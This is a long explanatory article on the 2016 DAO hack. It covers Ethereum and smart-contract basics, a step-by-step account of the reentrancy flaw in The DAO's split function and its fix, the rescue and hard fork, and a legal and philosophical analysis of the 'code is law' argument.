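# The DAO hack and the limits of literal code as binding law

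## Ethereum, smart contracts and The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that consisted of a computer program. It ran on Ethereum, a public network of computers with its own currency, ether. Between 30 April and 28 May 2016, thousands of people paid about 12 million ether into it, worth roughly $150 million at the time. On 17 June, an unknown person used a flaw in the program to move about 3.6 million ether out of the fund and into an account they controlled. The program had run exactly as written, although its programmers had not meant it to allow this. In July, most of the Ethereum network adopted new software that changed the ledger so that investors could get their money back. A minority refused the change and kept using the old ledger under the name Ethereum Classic.

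The dispute over the money was about what the investors had agreed to. Some people held that anyone who paid into such a fund accepted whatever the program did, a view that became known by the slogan "code is law". Others held that the program was only a means of carrying out what its creators and investors intended, and that the withdrawal was theft even if the program allowed it. Understanding either side requires some knowledge of what kind of program The DAO was, who runs such programs, and what it takes to change the ledger.

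### The ledger and the people who keep it

A blockchain is a list of transactions, grouped into blocks, with copies kept on many computers. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, explains how the copies stay in agreement without a bank or other central record-keeper. Each block contains a digest of the previous block, a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from that block's contents. Changing the contents even slightly gives a completely different digest. Anyone who altered an old transaction would therefore break the link to the blocks that follow, and everyone else could detect the change.

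The computers in the network are called nodes. A full node stores the whole ledger and checks new transactions against the rules, and anyone may run one on a public network such as Ethereum. In 2016, some nodes also belonged to miners, who competed to publish new blocks. A miner repeatedly computed the digest of a proposed block, changing one number each time, until a digest met the network's requirement. The winner received a payment in ether. This computing protected the ledger, because a dishonest miner who wanted to rewrite earlier entries would have had to outpace the rest of the network. Ethereum replaced mining with a method called proof of stake in 2022, according to a note now at the head of the *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2014).

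Two miners sometimes publish competing blocks at about the same time. Nodes then follow whichever chain grows longer, and transactions found only in the losing block go back into the queue. Users usually wait for several more blocks before treating a payment as settled. Yaga and colleagues accept the words "tamper evident and tamper resistant" for such ledgers but object to the more common "immutable". A party with more than half of the network's computing power could replace recent blocks, and software developers and users can together change the rules everyone uses to read the ledger.

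The Ethereum ledger records the state of accounts. Ethereum Homestead's *Account Types, Gas, and Transactions*, part of the project's early documentation, describes two types of account. A person controls an externally owned account with a private key, a secret number used to sign transactions. A program controls a contract account, which also has a balance in ether. All activity begins with a transaction from an externally owned account. A person can open any number of these accounts without giving a name or identification, so nobody can say exactly how many people invested in The DAO, and the attacker could stay anonymous.

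### Forks

No single party sets the rules of a public blockchain. Developers write the software and have a good deal of influence, but miners and other users can refuse to install it. Yaga and colleagues give an early example from Bitcoin, the first widely used cryptocurrency. In 2013 its developers released a version with a flaw that started two competing chains. They chose to go back to the old version, which invalidated some users' transactions on the abandoned chain. Developers also propose rule changes on purpose, and these take one of two forms.

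A soft fork tightens the rules in a way that old software still accepts. If a network halved its maximum block size, for example, old nodes would still accept the smaller blocks. Updated nodes would reject any block over the new limit that an old node published, so the new rule takes effect only if enough of the network adopts it.

A hard fork changes the rules in a way that old software rejects. If some users refuse to update, the network splits into two ledgers with a shared history, and anyone who held coins before the split holds them on both.

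### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program, stored on a blockchain, that holds assets and moves them when someone meets its conditions. The computer scientist Nick Szabo defined the term in 1994 as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". Despite its name, a smart contract need not be a legal contract, and it need not involve money. Yaga and colleagues, for example, wrote one that generates random numbers.

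Szabo compared smart contracts to a vending machine, and the Ethereum project's tutorial, *Introduction to smart contracts*, implements one in a few lines of code. The contract begins with a stock of 100 cupcakes. Anyone may call its purchase function, stating a number of cupcakes and attaching a payment in ether. The function checks that the payment is at least one ether per cupcake and that the stock is large enough. If both conditions hold, it moves the cupcakes from the machine's stock to the buyer's balance; otherwise the purchase fails. Only the owner, the account that put the contract on the ledger, can use a separate refill function.

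Every node that executes a contract must reach the same result, so the program can use only what is already on the ledger or what the caller supplies. It cannot look up a web page or a promise that someone made elsewhere. The caller pays a fee, known as gas, for the computation. Each call also has a computing limit, and if the call exceeds it, execution stops and the network discards the transaction.

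Contracts can also hold ether and call other contracts, and both abilities matter a great deal for what happened to The DAO. Sending ether to a contract counts as a call, so the recipient's code runs when the ether arrives. That code can make its own calls before the paying contract has finished running. Programmers have to allow for this when they write contracts that pay out money.

No one can edit a contract after deployment, the step that places it on the ledger. Developers may therefore be unable to repair a faulty contract, according to Ethereum's guide *Upgrading smart contracts*. Programmers who want to be able to change a contract must plan for it beforehand, typically by putting the working logic in a separate contract that they can replace later.

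### Literal specification and intent

A parent tells a child to stay at the table until the plate is empty, and the child feeds the dinner to the dog. The child has satisfied the literal specification, which is the exact rule that a system executes or is scored against. But the parent wanted the child to eat, so the rule has failed in its intent, which is what its author wanted it to achieve.

The cupcake contract has the same gap, and the program is short enough for anyone to find it. The price condition is "at least" one ether per cupcake, so a buyer who attaches five ether for a single cupcake receives one cupcake and no change. The contract also has no function for withdrawing money, so every ether that customers paid would stay in it for good. The tutorial presumably leaves out refunds and withdrawals to keep the example short. But if someone deployed the code as it stands, the nodes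 would execute only those lines, regardless of the owner's obvious wish to be paid.

Intent also has to belong to somebody. The owner of the machine might be happy to keep the change, but the buyer would want it back. The DAO had programmers, volunteers who supervised its payments, and thousands of investors, and they may not all have wanted the same things from the code.

### How The DAO came about

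The code came from Slock.it, a small German company that wanted to connect door locks to the blockchain so that owners could rent out flats or other property and receive payment directly. Christoph Jentzsch, one of its founders, wrote most of the code. *The History of the DAO and Lessons Learned* (Jentzsch, 2016) describes how the project grew in steps. Slock.it first wrote a simple crowdfunding contract for itself. It then let the buyers of its tokens vote on how the company should use the money. Next, it gave them control over the money itself, which the contract would release only after a vote on a detailed proposal. In the last version, the investors would form their own organisation, and Slock.it would be one of many companies offering to work for it.

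Such a body is called a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, and people run it through smart contracts. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, had promoted the idea, but little had come of it before 2016. In *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, a study of The DAO and its online community, DuPont (2017) dates Jentzsch's white paper to 15 March 2016 and puts the program at about 900 lines. Slock.it published the code for anyone to use. When version 1.0 came out, several people deployed copies, and by Jentzsch's account the community chose The DAO from among them at random.

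The fund began in this odd way because Slock.it wanted it to be independent of the company. DuPont notes that as the fund grew, Slock.it insisted more and more that it neither owned nor ran The DAO. Some in the community had doubts about this, since Slock.it had designed the fund and was also the leading candidate for its money.

### The sale

The sale lasted 28 days. A buyer sent ether to the contract, and the contract credited the buyer's account with tokens, at first 100 for each ether. The price rose on a fixed schedule as the sale went on, officially to reward early buyers for taking a greater risk. The tokens carried votes and a claim on whatever income the funded projects produced, and holders could trade them once the sale had closed. (The US Securities and Exchange Commission, the SEC (2017), later found that they were securities.)

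The accounts agree closely on how much ether The DAO raised, but less well on its value. Jentzsch gives about 12 million ether and $150 million. DuPont gives 11,994,260.98 ether, about 14% of all the ether then in existence, but values it at $250 million. The difference must come from the exchange rate, which was rising fast. *Distributed Governance*, a law review article on The DAO, reports that one ether traded at about $0.90 in December 2015 and nearly $15 by May 2016. Even at $15, the fund would have held no more than $180 million, and DuPont's total requires a price of about $21. The lower figure therefore seems better for the close of the sale, and the higher one may reflect a later price. There is only an estimate of the number of investors, which DuPont puts at 10,000 to 20,000.

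Either way, the sum was far larger than Slock.it had expected. Jentzsch calls it an order of magnitude more than anyone could have foreseen. He adds that the team had deliberately kept the code simple and left out more elaborate voting schemes.

### Proposals and votes

The DAO could only hold ether and pay it out, so it needed contractors to build anything. Any token holder could apply by submitting a proposal for a payment. The applicant put down a deposit and got it back if enough holders voted. Debate lasted at least two weeks, and each holder's vote counted in proportion to their tokens. When the debate period ended, any holder could call a function that counted the votes. If a majority was in favour and turnout was sufficient, the same function carried out the proposal and sent the ether.

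The turnout requirement rose with the amount at stake. The minimum number of tokens that had to take part was

q = T/5 + (T/3) × (E/F)

where T is the number of all tokens, E the ether that the proposal asked for, and F all the ether The DAO had ever received. A very small request needed a turnout of 20%. A request for a quarter of the ether needed about 28%, and a request for all of it 53.3%. Since a simple majority of the votes cast was enough, holders of little more than a tenth of the tokens could approve a small payment.

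Several plans were circulating by the end of May. Slock.it wanted money for its locks, a French company wanted it for a ride-sharing vehicle, and DuPont and some fellow researchers wanted it for a charity that would look after a pod of orcas. None of these plans became a formal proposal before the attack.

### The curators and the split

Under token voting, someone who acquired 51% of the tokens could propose to send the whole fund to himself and then vote the proposal through. The designers knew of this weakness, and The DAO had two defences against it.

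The DAO had curators, who kept a list of the addresses that could receive ether from the fund. The contract would not pay any other address, even if token holders voted for the payment. The curators were volunteers well known in the Ethereum community, including Buterin. DuPont counts twelve of them, and others count eleven. Their main job was to protect investors who did not follow the votes and would not notice an attack in time. The fund was designed to do without managers, but it relied on these trusted people to stop the worst payments. Token holders could vote to replace them.

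The other defence was the split, which let a minority leave with its money. A dissenting holder submitted a special proposal naming a new curator. The proposal required no deposit, because a hostile majority could have set the deposit too high for anyone to afford. It also had no minimum turnout, so a single holder could leave alone. Debate took seven days, half the minimum for an ordinary proposal, which gave dissenters time to leave before a hostile payment went through. Holders who had voted for the new curator could then call the split function. It moved each caller's share of the ether into a child DAO, a new copy of the contract under the new curator, and cancelled the caller's tokens in the old fund. A holder with 1% of the tokens was meant to withdraw 1% of the ether, and only once. Holders who left also kept their claim on future income from projects their money had already helped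 fund.

Critics objected to these arrangements before the fund had spent anything. *Distributed Governance* describes how the exit itself could skew votes towards approval, because cautious holders might leave instead of voting against a bad proposal. On 26 May, two days before the sale closed, the researchers Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir and Emin Gün Sirer published a paper that, in DuPont's summary, set out eight such strategic risks, and they called for a moratorium. Their paper dealt with voters' incentives, not errors in the code.

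Leaving was also slow because a holder's ether went first to the child DAO, where further waiting periods applied. According to DuPont, nobody could have fully withdrawn their money before 15 July 2016. Repairs were slow too, because Slock.it could not edit the deployed contract. Moving the fund to an improved version required a vote of the token holders, like any other decision, with at least two weeks of debate. The attacker exploited an error in the split function.

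## How the attacker withdrew 3.6 million ether

The split function, splitDAO, made a payment to a departing investor just before it cancelled the investor's tokens. If the investor's account was a contract, the payment triggered that contract's code. The attacker wrote a contract that responded to the payment by calling splitDAO again.

### The split function, step by step

A pseudonymous developer, DeviateFish, in *Annotated source code of the DAO*, reproduces the program with comments on each part. When a token holder called splitDAO, it carried out these steps in order:

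1. It checked that the caller held tokens, that voting on the split proposal had ended, and that the caller had voted for it.
2. If nobody had yet left under this proposal, it created the child DAO and stored two figures: the ether then in The DAO, less any deposits (splitBalance), and the number of tokens then in existence (totalSupply).
3. It computed the caller's share of the ether and moved it to the child DAO.
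4. It moved the matching claim on future income.
5. It wrote a log entry about the caller's tokens.
6. It called another function, withdrawRewardFor, to pay the caller any income still due from funded projects.
7. It subtracted the caller's tokens from the total and set the caller's balance to zero.

The formula in step 3 was

ether moved = balance × splitBalance / totalSupply

where balance is the number of tokens in the caller's account at that moment. The other two figures are the ones stored in step 2, so everyone who left under the same proposal got the same rate. For an ordinary investor the order of the steps made no difference. The ether moved, the income arrived, and the tokens disappeared.

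Step 6 was the dangerous one. An Ethereum contract can have a default function, which runs whenever ether arrives without other instructions. The programmers paid the income with the command `call`, which gives the recipient's code all the computing allowance left in the transaction. They could have used `send`, which gives it too little to do much. In a second post, *The DAO*, DeviateFish reports having replicated the attack and observes that a simple payment needed only `send`. The programmers had used `send` elsewhere in the same program to return deposits.

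The DAO had not funded any projects by June, so it had no income to distribute, but this did not protect it. Daian (2016) showed in *Analysis of the DAO exploit* that withdrawRewardFor made the payment even if the amount was zero, and that a payment of zero still ran the recipient's code. The income account in fact held a tiny balance. The attacker's contracts collected 0.00000002 ether from it on each call, which left a trail of small payments that Daian could follow.

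### A worked example

Suppose a fund has issued 10,000 tokens and holds 10,000 ether. An attacker has 100 tokens, which entitle them to 100 × 10,000 / 10,000 = 100 ether. The attacker's contract calls splitDAO, which moves 100 ether to the child DAO. At step 6, splitDAO pays the attacker's contract its income. The contract's default function then calls splitDAO again before the first call finishes step 6.

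The balance is still 100, so the second call passes every check and moves another 100 ether. It then reaches its own step 6, which triggers a third call.

| Call | Token balance at step 3 | Ether moved | Total in the child DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| … | 100 | 100 | … |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |

The attacker's contract stops making new calls after the twentieth, so call 20 goes on to step 7 and sets the balance to zero. The nineteen earlier calls then finish in turn, each setting the balance to zero again. The attacker was entitled to 100 ether but has moved 2,000. The other investors hold 9,900 tokens that should be worth 9,900 ether, but only 8,000 ether is left for them to share.

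The main fault was that the balance stayed at 100 throughout the twenty calls. The stored figures also helped the attacker, but if step 3 had used the fund's current ether instead, each payment would have been only 1% smaller than the one before, and the calls would still have moved about 1,820 ether.

### Using the same tokens again

Nested calls alone would have made the theft expensive, because Ethereum limits how much one transaction can do and the attacker's tokens would have been gone at the end of each transaction. *TheDAO hack FAQ* (Köppelmann and others, 2016), a guide that Ethereum users edited together, points out that with 20 calls per transaction the attacker would have needed to put up a twentieth of the final sum. For 3.6 million ether, that is about 182,000 ether, worth well over $2 million.

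To avoid losing the tokens, the attacker's contract used The DAO's ordinary transfer function to send them to a second account before the innermost call finished. When the waiting calls reached step 7, they set to zero a balance that was already empty, and the attacker could use the tokens again in the next transaction. The DAO barred investors from transferring tokens while a vote they had joined was open, but a split could begin only after its vote had closed, so the bar no longer applied.

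In the worked example, the attacker would now empty the fund in five transactions and still own 100 tokens. The stored figures matter more here because they keep each payment at 100 ether even as the fund shrinks.

### The attack of 17 June

The attack used The DAO's proposal number 59, a split titled "Lonely, so Lonely". Like any split, it needed a week of voting, and Daian suggests that nobody had a reason to look at it closely. Daian is more confident than the writers of the FAQ that the attacker wrote the proposal, since the attacker could have joined somebody else's. At the time, people could buy tokens for less than 0.01 ether each and redeem them for 0.01 through a split, so honest traders also had a motive to propose one. The two contracts that held the tokens and made the nested calls are firmer evidence of preparation, because the attacker put them on the ledger two days before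 the attack.

The attacker drained the ether in a few hours on 17 June. Daian estimates that each transaction contained about 30 nested calls, while the FAQ gives 20 and adds that somebody still has to look up the exact number. Daian attributes the limit on nesting to a cap on call depth, and the FAQ attributes it to the size of the transactions. According to the FAQ, the attacker repeated the process roughly 250 times from each of two addresses. That makes between 10,000 and 15,000 payments, averaging 240 to 360 ether each. The attacker therefore needed tokens worth only a few hundred ether, about a ten-thousandth of what they took.

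The attacker withdrew 3,641,694 ether in total, which the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2016) valued at $55.4 million that day. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026), a retrospective by one of the fund's early critics, puts the attacker's holding at 5% of all ether, with another 10% still at risk in the fund. Every remaining investor shared the loss. By the FAQ's figures, the ether behind each token fell 31%, from 0.01 to 0.006857.

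The attacker could probably have taken the rest. According to the FAQ, the draining stopped when Vitalik Buterin published a notice that mentioned possible changes to Ethereum's software. The FAQ assumes that the attacker left some money behind in the hope of making such a change less likely, but this is a guess, because the attacker never explained their motives.

### The comment about burning tokens

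The programmers labelled step 5 of the split function with the comment "Burn DAO Tokens", where burning means destroying. But the line below the comment uses an instruction called Transfer, with a capital T, which only adds an entry to a log and leaves every balance unchanged. The program also has a function called transfer, with a small t, which does move tokens.

The code does not support the claim that a single mistyped letter cost investors $55 million. The line supplies the sender, the recipient and the amount, which are the three values the log entry requires. The transfer function accepts only a recipient and an amount, so changing the letter would have produced a line that did not work. It seems more likely that the programmers wanted a log entry at this point and left the burning itself to step 7, where the code carries it out. DeviateFish makes the narrower criticism that the program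 logged the burning before it had happened.

The comments are better evidence of what the programmers wanted. According to a description of splitDAO in the same file, the function sends "the sender's portion" of the remaining ether to the new DAO and burns the sender's tokens. There is also a notice to users that the step cannot be undone. These comments leave little doubt that the programmers meant each token to count once.

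Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), published on the day of the attack, questions whether the event was a hack at all, because The DAO had no independent specification and hardly any comments, so nobody could show that the program had departed from its intended behavior. That may be fair for much of the code, but it is too strong for this function, whose intended result was stated in plain English in the source file. However, the network does not execute comments. They record the programmers' intent, but they don't establish what each investor had read or accepted, or whether the attacker was bound by that intent.

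DeviateFish suspects that the error was deliberate. The function for refunding buyers if the sale had failed also contained it, and DeviateFish argues that programmers who clearly understood the difference between send and call had left an escape route in almost every part of the fund. DeviateFish admits that the case is circumstantial. A habit of paying first and updating the records afterwards, which other programmers also had at the time, would produce the same pattern.

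### The corrected order

A safe version of the function finishes all its bookkeeping before it pays anyone:

1. Check that the caller holds tokens and may split.
2. Compute the caller's share of the ether and any income due.
3. Subtract the tokens from the total and set the caller's balance to zero.
4. Move the share to the child DAO.
5. Pay the income.

The attacker's contract could still call the function again at step 5, but the new call would read a balance of zero at step 1 and stop. In the worked example, the attacker would leave with 100 ether. Step 2 has to compute both the share and the income because The DAO calculated both from the token balance. If the programmers had only moved the reset to an earlier line, honest investors would have lost their income when they left.

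In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, published during the attack, Buterin (2016) told other programmers to be very careful about recursive calls, which lead back into the same function. He also advised them to keep the value in most contracts below about $10 million until better tools existed, such as ones that check programs by mathematical proof.

### What people knew beforehand

The best-known warning concerned a different kind of problem, the incentives that the rules gave investors. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) listed seven ways in which the rules encouraged investors to vote or leave for strategic reasons. (DuPont's count of eight may come from a different version.) One was an "ambush", in which a large investor waits until the last minute and then votes through a proposal that benefits only themselves. Opponents would have delayed voting until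 then, because anyone who voted against a proposal could not leave before the vote ended. According to the Fortune retrospective, the attacker exploited some of the vulnerabilities that the critics had warned about. That gives the paper too much credit, since it was about incentives, although it did identify leaving the fund as a weak point.

Others had already identified the type of flaw the attacker used. Hacking Distributed notes that the security firm Least Authority had warned of reentrancy in its audit of Ethereum. Then, on 9 June, the entrepreneur Peter Vessenes described it in a blog post, *More Ethereum Attacks*. His example, which BokkyPooBah, a contributor to a question-and-answer site about Ethereum, reproduces, is a tiny contract that keeps a balance for each user. Its withdrawal function sends a user the whole balance before setting it to zero, so a recipient whose default function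 calls for another withdrawal is paid again. The split function had the same fault, but the payment was hidden inside a second function.

Slock.it responded on 12 June with a post by Stephan Tual, one of its founders, titled "No DAO funds at risk". Gerard's critical history, *The DAO*, lists it among the warnings and reassurances of those weeks. According to the security company WithSecure (2016), Tual acknowledged that a similar project, MakerDAO, had a recursive call bug, but gave an assurance that The DAO was safe. Slock.it reasoned that the exposed function paid out income, and there was no income to steal. But the attacker needed only the moment when The DAO tried to pay out income, whether or not there was any.

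Slock.it also prepared version 1.1 of the code, in which withdrawRewardFor recorded each payment before making it. Daian shows that this would not have stopped the attack. On the second call no income would have been due, but the function would still have made a payment of zero, which would have run the attacker's code as before, with splitDAO still using the old token balance. He thinks reviewers missed the problem because they examined one function at a time. The corrected withdrawRewardFor was safe by itself, and splitDAO was unsafe only because it called another function that made a payment. According to Hacking Distributed, even the designer of Solidity, the language in which Slock.it wrote The DAO, had reviewed the code.

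A correct diagnosis on 12 June probably would not have saved the money. WithSecure criticises the developers for postponing the fix, but the vote needed to install it would have ended on 26 June at the earliest. Investors who proposed a split on 12 June could not have used it until 19 June. They could have sold their tokens, but that would only have passed the loss to the buyers. The only quick way to protect the ether was to take it first, through a split whose vote had already closed.

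### The holding period and the rescue

The attacker could not yet spend the ether, because it was still in a child DAO. Every child DAO began with a 27-day creation period, during which other people who had voted for the same split could still join. Its owner could propose a payout only after that period, and the proposal needed the usual two weeks of debate. For ether that left The DAO on 17 June, the creation period ended on 14 July and the earliest payout was around 28 July. The delay gave the Ethereum community time to decide whether to intervene.

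Mark and colleagues had criticized the same arrangement in their May paper. They described a "stalking attack", in which somebody follows an investor into a child DAO, buys at least 53% of its tokens and blocks every attempt to withdraw, perhaps to demand a ransom. Defenders might have tried this against the attacker, or used the same flaw to drain the attacker's child DAO. But they would have needed tokens in that child DAO, and according to the FAQ, the attacker was most likely its only member.

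The roughly 8 million ether still in the original fund was exposed to anyone who could copy the attack. A group of white-hat hackers, who exploit flaws to protect the owners, had prepared to remove it themselves. They acted on 21 June, after noticing that somebody had started draining the fund again, a few ether at a time. Because the formula paid out in proportion to the caller's token balance, one member contributed 100,000 tokens to speed up the rescue, knowing he might lose them. Other attackers joined in, and the most efficient made up to 30 nested calls of up to 200 ether each. The white-hat group, which became known as the Robin Hood Group, moved more than 7 million ether into child DAOs.

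This ether was not yet safe either, because the new child DAOs contained the same flaw. Daian found evidence that the original attacker had voted for every split proposal due to finish after their own, apparently to get tokens in any child DAO that other people used. The attacker could then repeat the attack there once its creation period ended. The FAQ predicted that without a change to Ethereum's rules, the two sides would keep following each other into new splits, and investors without technical knowledge would probably lose everything.

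After the hard fork, the Robin Hood Group used another of the program's flaws while trying to recover ether that people had sent to the old contract, apparently by mistake. Each token carried a record of the income already paid on it. Someone who moved tokens in the middle of a payment, as the attacker had done, could create a few tokens with a very large record of past income. DeviateFish explains that an account holding such tokens could no longer split, because withdrawRewardFor stopped with an error whenever past income exceeded the amount due. The group could therefore prevent other people from following it into a child DAO. In February 2026, white-hat hackers carried out another small rescue from a contract of the same era.

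Nobody has proved who the original attacker was. The attacker funded their accounts through ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange service, and the FAQ reports no obvious link to a person. Rumours on social media described a $3 million bet against ether placed just before the attack. Daian calls the rumours unsubstantiated but notes that such a bet would have made money even if the community had taken the ether back. In 2022 the journalist Laura Shin named an Austrian programmer, the former head of a cryptocurrency company, as the likely attacker, based on work that traced the later movement of the money, but he denied it.

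## The argument that the code permitted the withdrawal

On 18 June 2016, the day after the attack, someone posted an open letter online signed "The Attacker". The writer claimed to have earned the ether by using a feature of the program and called any attempt to take it back theft. The letter may well be a hoax, but it plainly states an argument that others also made: the investors had agreed to the code, and the code permitted the withdrawal, so the withdrawal was legitimate. People often summarize this argument as "code is law", a slogan they also use for two other claims that help the attacker much less.

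### Three meanings of "code is law"

The American law professor Lawrence Lessig made the phrase "code is law" famous. Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, makes the descriptive claim that software and hardware regulate what people can do online, much as laws do. His main example is the internet's basic protocols, which carry data without examining its content or identifying the sender. This makes it hard for a government to control who says what, so the protocols protect free speech without any statute. Other designs work against liberty. A website that admits only adults could ask for a certificate that proves only a visitor's age, or for one that also reveals the visitor's name, address and occupation, so whoever designs the certificate decides how much privacy visitors have.

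The descriptive claim does not imply that people should accept what software does. Lessig stressed that people write code and can change it, and he wanted the public to test it against constitutional values, as they would test an act of Congress. One of his examples is RealJukebox, a music program that secretly examined users' hard disks and sent information to its maker. The software allowed this, but Lessig thought the law should intervene. If the law treated such data as the user's property, he wrote, taking it without permission would be theft. He could therefore have agreed that The DAO's program let somebody remove the ether and still have called that person a thief.

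Later writers have complained that cryptocurrency enthusiasts misread Lessig. Myers, in *"Code Is Law" Shall Be The Whole Of The Law*, points out that the phrase describes how code works and does not prescribe anything, although it became an early slogan of the Ethereum community. *The unbearable memeness of being* (The Block, 2019) calls it an out-of-context quotation that people took to mean software could literally become law and replace human institutions.

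The contractual claim is that a smart contract's code is the whole agreement between its users. Kolber (2018), in *Not-So-Smart Blockchain Contracts and Artificial Responsibility*, attributes this view to "purists" who denounced efforts to undo the withdrawal. Their version of the slogan was "the code is the contract". In their view, the attacker had taken out money on terms everyone had accepted.

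The finality claim is that nobody may reverse a result once the ledger has recorded it. Arvicco (2016), in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, defends this claim on behalf of Ethereum Classic and insists that it has nothing to do with contract law or criminal law. He compares it to gravity. Someone who pushes a piano out of a window and kills a passer-by has broken no law of physics, but that is no defence in court. Likewise, a transaction can be final on the ledger and still be a crime. Arvicco wanted the ordinary legal system to deal with such crimes and the network to leave its records unchanged.

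A person can hold any one of these claims without the other two. Lessig held the descriptive claim and wanted people to be able to override code. Arvicco held the finality claim and rejected the contractual one. Someone could also hold the contractual claim alone. For example, two firms might agree to be bound by the delivery price that a program on an office computer sets. The program cannot stop either firm from refusing to pay, so it doesn't constrain them as a law would, and they might accept a court correcting a payment afterwards.

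The attacker needs the contractual claim because only that claim gives the attacker a right to the ether against the people who had paid it in. The descriptive claim establishes only that the program allowed the withdrawal. The finality claim would protect the ledger entry, but a court could still order the attacker to return the ether in a new transaction.

### The open letter

Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, reported that the letter appeared on Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text anonymously. The full text survives in *Ethereum* (2016), a message that "nettime's substance investor", a pseudonymous contributor to the nettime mailing list, forwarded on 4 July. The letter's writer claims to have studied the code, found a feature "where splitting is rewarded with additional ether", and used it to have "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether".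 An unnamed law firm had supposedly advised that this complied with American criminal and tort law. The writer adds that a fork of either kind would amount to seizure and destroy confidence in Ethereum and in smart contracts generally, and threatens legal action against anyone who helps with one.

The exact sum in the letter doesn't show that the attacker wrote it, since anyone could read that sum on the public ledger. A signature could have shown this, since anyone can check whether it matches the attacker's account, and the letter ended with what looked like one. CryptoCoinsNews reports that Vitalik Buterin doubted it on sight because its first byte, 0x5f, did not match any standard signature encoding he knew. He would not believe the attacker wrote the letter until he saw a proper signature. The copy on nettime, from more than two weeks later, has the same first byte. A reader's comment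 under Live Bitcoin News' *DAO Attacker Says 3m Ether Loss is Legal*, signed Jonathan Toomim, calls the signature invalid and the writer almost certainly a troll. That is only a comment on a news site, but there is no good evidence that the letter was genuine.

The letter therefore can't tell us what the attacker believed. Its argument does not depend on its author, though, and it has three premises:

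1. Under The DAO's terms, its code controls.
2. The investors accepted those terms.
3. Whatever the code executes, the terms allow.

The code executed the withdrawals, which nobody disputes. It follows that the terms allowed them and that the attacker rightfully claimed the ether.

The letter's writer does not rely on this argument alone. The letter repeatedly calls the extra payments a feature, once an "intentional" one, and suggests that the programmers included it to encourage people to create child DAOs. If only the code counts, the programmers' aims are irrelevant. The suggestion is also false on the available evidence, since a comment in the source file describes the split as sending a departing holder's own portion. Perhaps the writer expected few readers to accept that the code's permission was enough without some hint that someone had intended the payments.

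### Whether the terms put the code in charge

The letter quotes in full the main paragraph of "Explanation of Terms and Disclaimer", a page on The DAO's website. It said that the terms were in the smart contract at a stated address on the Ethereum blockchain, and that descriptions in English were for educational purposes and could not add any obligation or guarantee. If a description and the program differed, "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation". Rodrigues (2019), in *Law and the Blockchain*, describes the promise of The DAO as code that was an unalterable "law" on which every participant could rely.

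The difficulty with this argument is that it relies on a paragraph written in English on a web page to rank the code above other documents. The program contains no instruction that does this, and a node could not execute one if it did. Because the code gets its authority from the web page, people have to interpret that page as they would any other text.

The paragraph's wording isn't especially clear. "The DAO Creation" might mean the founding of the fund and everything that followed. But the website also called buying tokens "creating" them, and on that reading the paragraph covers only the sale, including how many tokens a buyer got for each ether, and doesn't determine what a holder could withdraw in June. In *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights*, published in Bitcoin Magazine shortly after the attack, the lawyer Andrew Hinkes thought that the paragraph also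 referred to the code for the fund's later operation, but that the disclaimer of warranties on the same page seemed to apply only to the creation of tokens.

A hostile reader could also argue that the sentence cancels itself. If nothing on the page can add an obligation, it is hard to see how the page can oblige an investor to accept the code as supreme.

The best defence is that ordinary contracts routinely let another text or source set their terms. A lease can include a schedule that overrides the summary on its front page, and a sale contract can tie the price to a published index. Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, accepts that a legal contract may take its price from an equation or from the output of a program. A sensible reader would conclude that the website was withdrawing its descriptions of the fund as promises, and would still treat the paragraph that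 withdrew them as valid.

This defence seems right about simple mismatches between the website and the code. If the website had described a debate period of two weeks and the code had allowed only ten days, an investor would have had little ground for complaint. But the defence treats the paragraph as ordinary contract language, so the attacker cannot object when others interpret it as they would any other contract. They can ask whether the "functionality" of the code meant everything it could do or what it was for, and whether a clause about mismatched descriptions was meant to cover an error that neither side knew about.

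Elsewhere, the same website named Slock.it's public code repository as the "sole source" of the terms for creating tokens. Hinkes notes that this conflicts with the paragraph about the blockchain address unless the code in both places was identical. Slock.it could edit the repository but not the deployed contract, so the two versions could easily come to differ.

A file in the repository was a bigger problem for the letter. It described the word "contract" in the code as "a programming convention" and stated that using the software did not in itself create a legally binding contract anywhere. Without a contract, the attacker had no contractual right to the ether, and the investors had no contractual right against the attacker. Hinkes expected the investors to have to rely on other kinds of claim, although he thought a court might find a contract despite the denial. The attacker could answer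 that the paragraph on the website overrides the file, but that paragraph stops other documents from adding obligations and guarantees, and denying that a contract exists does not add any.

The contract scholar Gregory Klass notes that legal scholars disagree about whether using a smart contract always produces a legal contract, and about whether its code is comparable to a written agreement.

### What the investors accepted

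As Hinkes observes, people could buy tokens without looking at the website, the repository or the code, so some investors may never have seen the terms. The website carried a warning not to create tokens without understanding and agreeing with the terms in the code, but very few investors probably met that condition.

An investor who read the website but could not read the program might have agreed to every result the program could produce, including results nobody had yet noticed. Or she might have agreed to the arrangement the website described, with votes, curators and a right to leave with her own share, and accepted the program as the means of running it. The terms support the first reading, but the second is a much more plausible account of what she had in mind when she paid. Kolber argues along these lines that the code does not contain the parties' whole agreement, so the purists'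 slogan cannot settle whether anyone should have undone the withdrawal.

She had accepted some risk. The website warned that weaknesses or bugs in the software could cause holders to lose their tokens or ether, and it separately warned of "unforeseen attack vectors". These warnings might have left her with no claim against Slock.it. But a person who accepts the risk of losing money has not agreed that whoever takes it may keep it. A traveller who leaves a suitcase beneath a sign saying "luggage left at owner's risk" may have no claim against the railway company, but a stranger who takes it is still a thief. The warnings also weaken the letter's argument, because the terms describe this kind of event as a weakness or an attack and never mention a reward.

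Blaming the programmers does not make the attacker less responsible. Bruce Fenton, who had invested in The DAO, took this view in Motherboard's *The biggest hacker whodunnit of the summer*. He called the attacker's behaviour unethical and said the people who had programmed a bad contract were the next most responsible.

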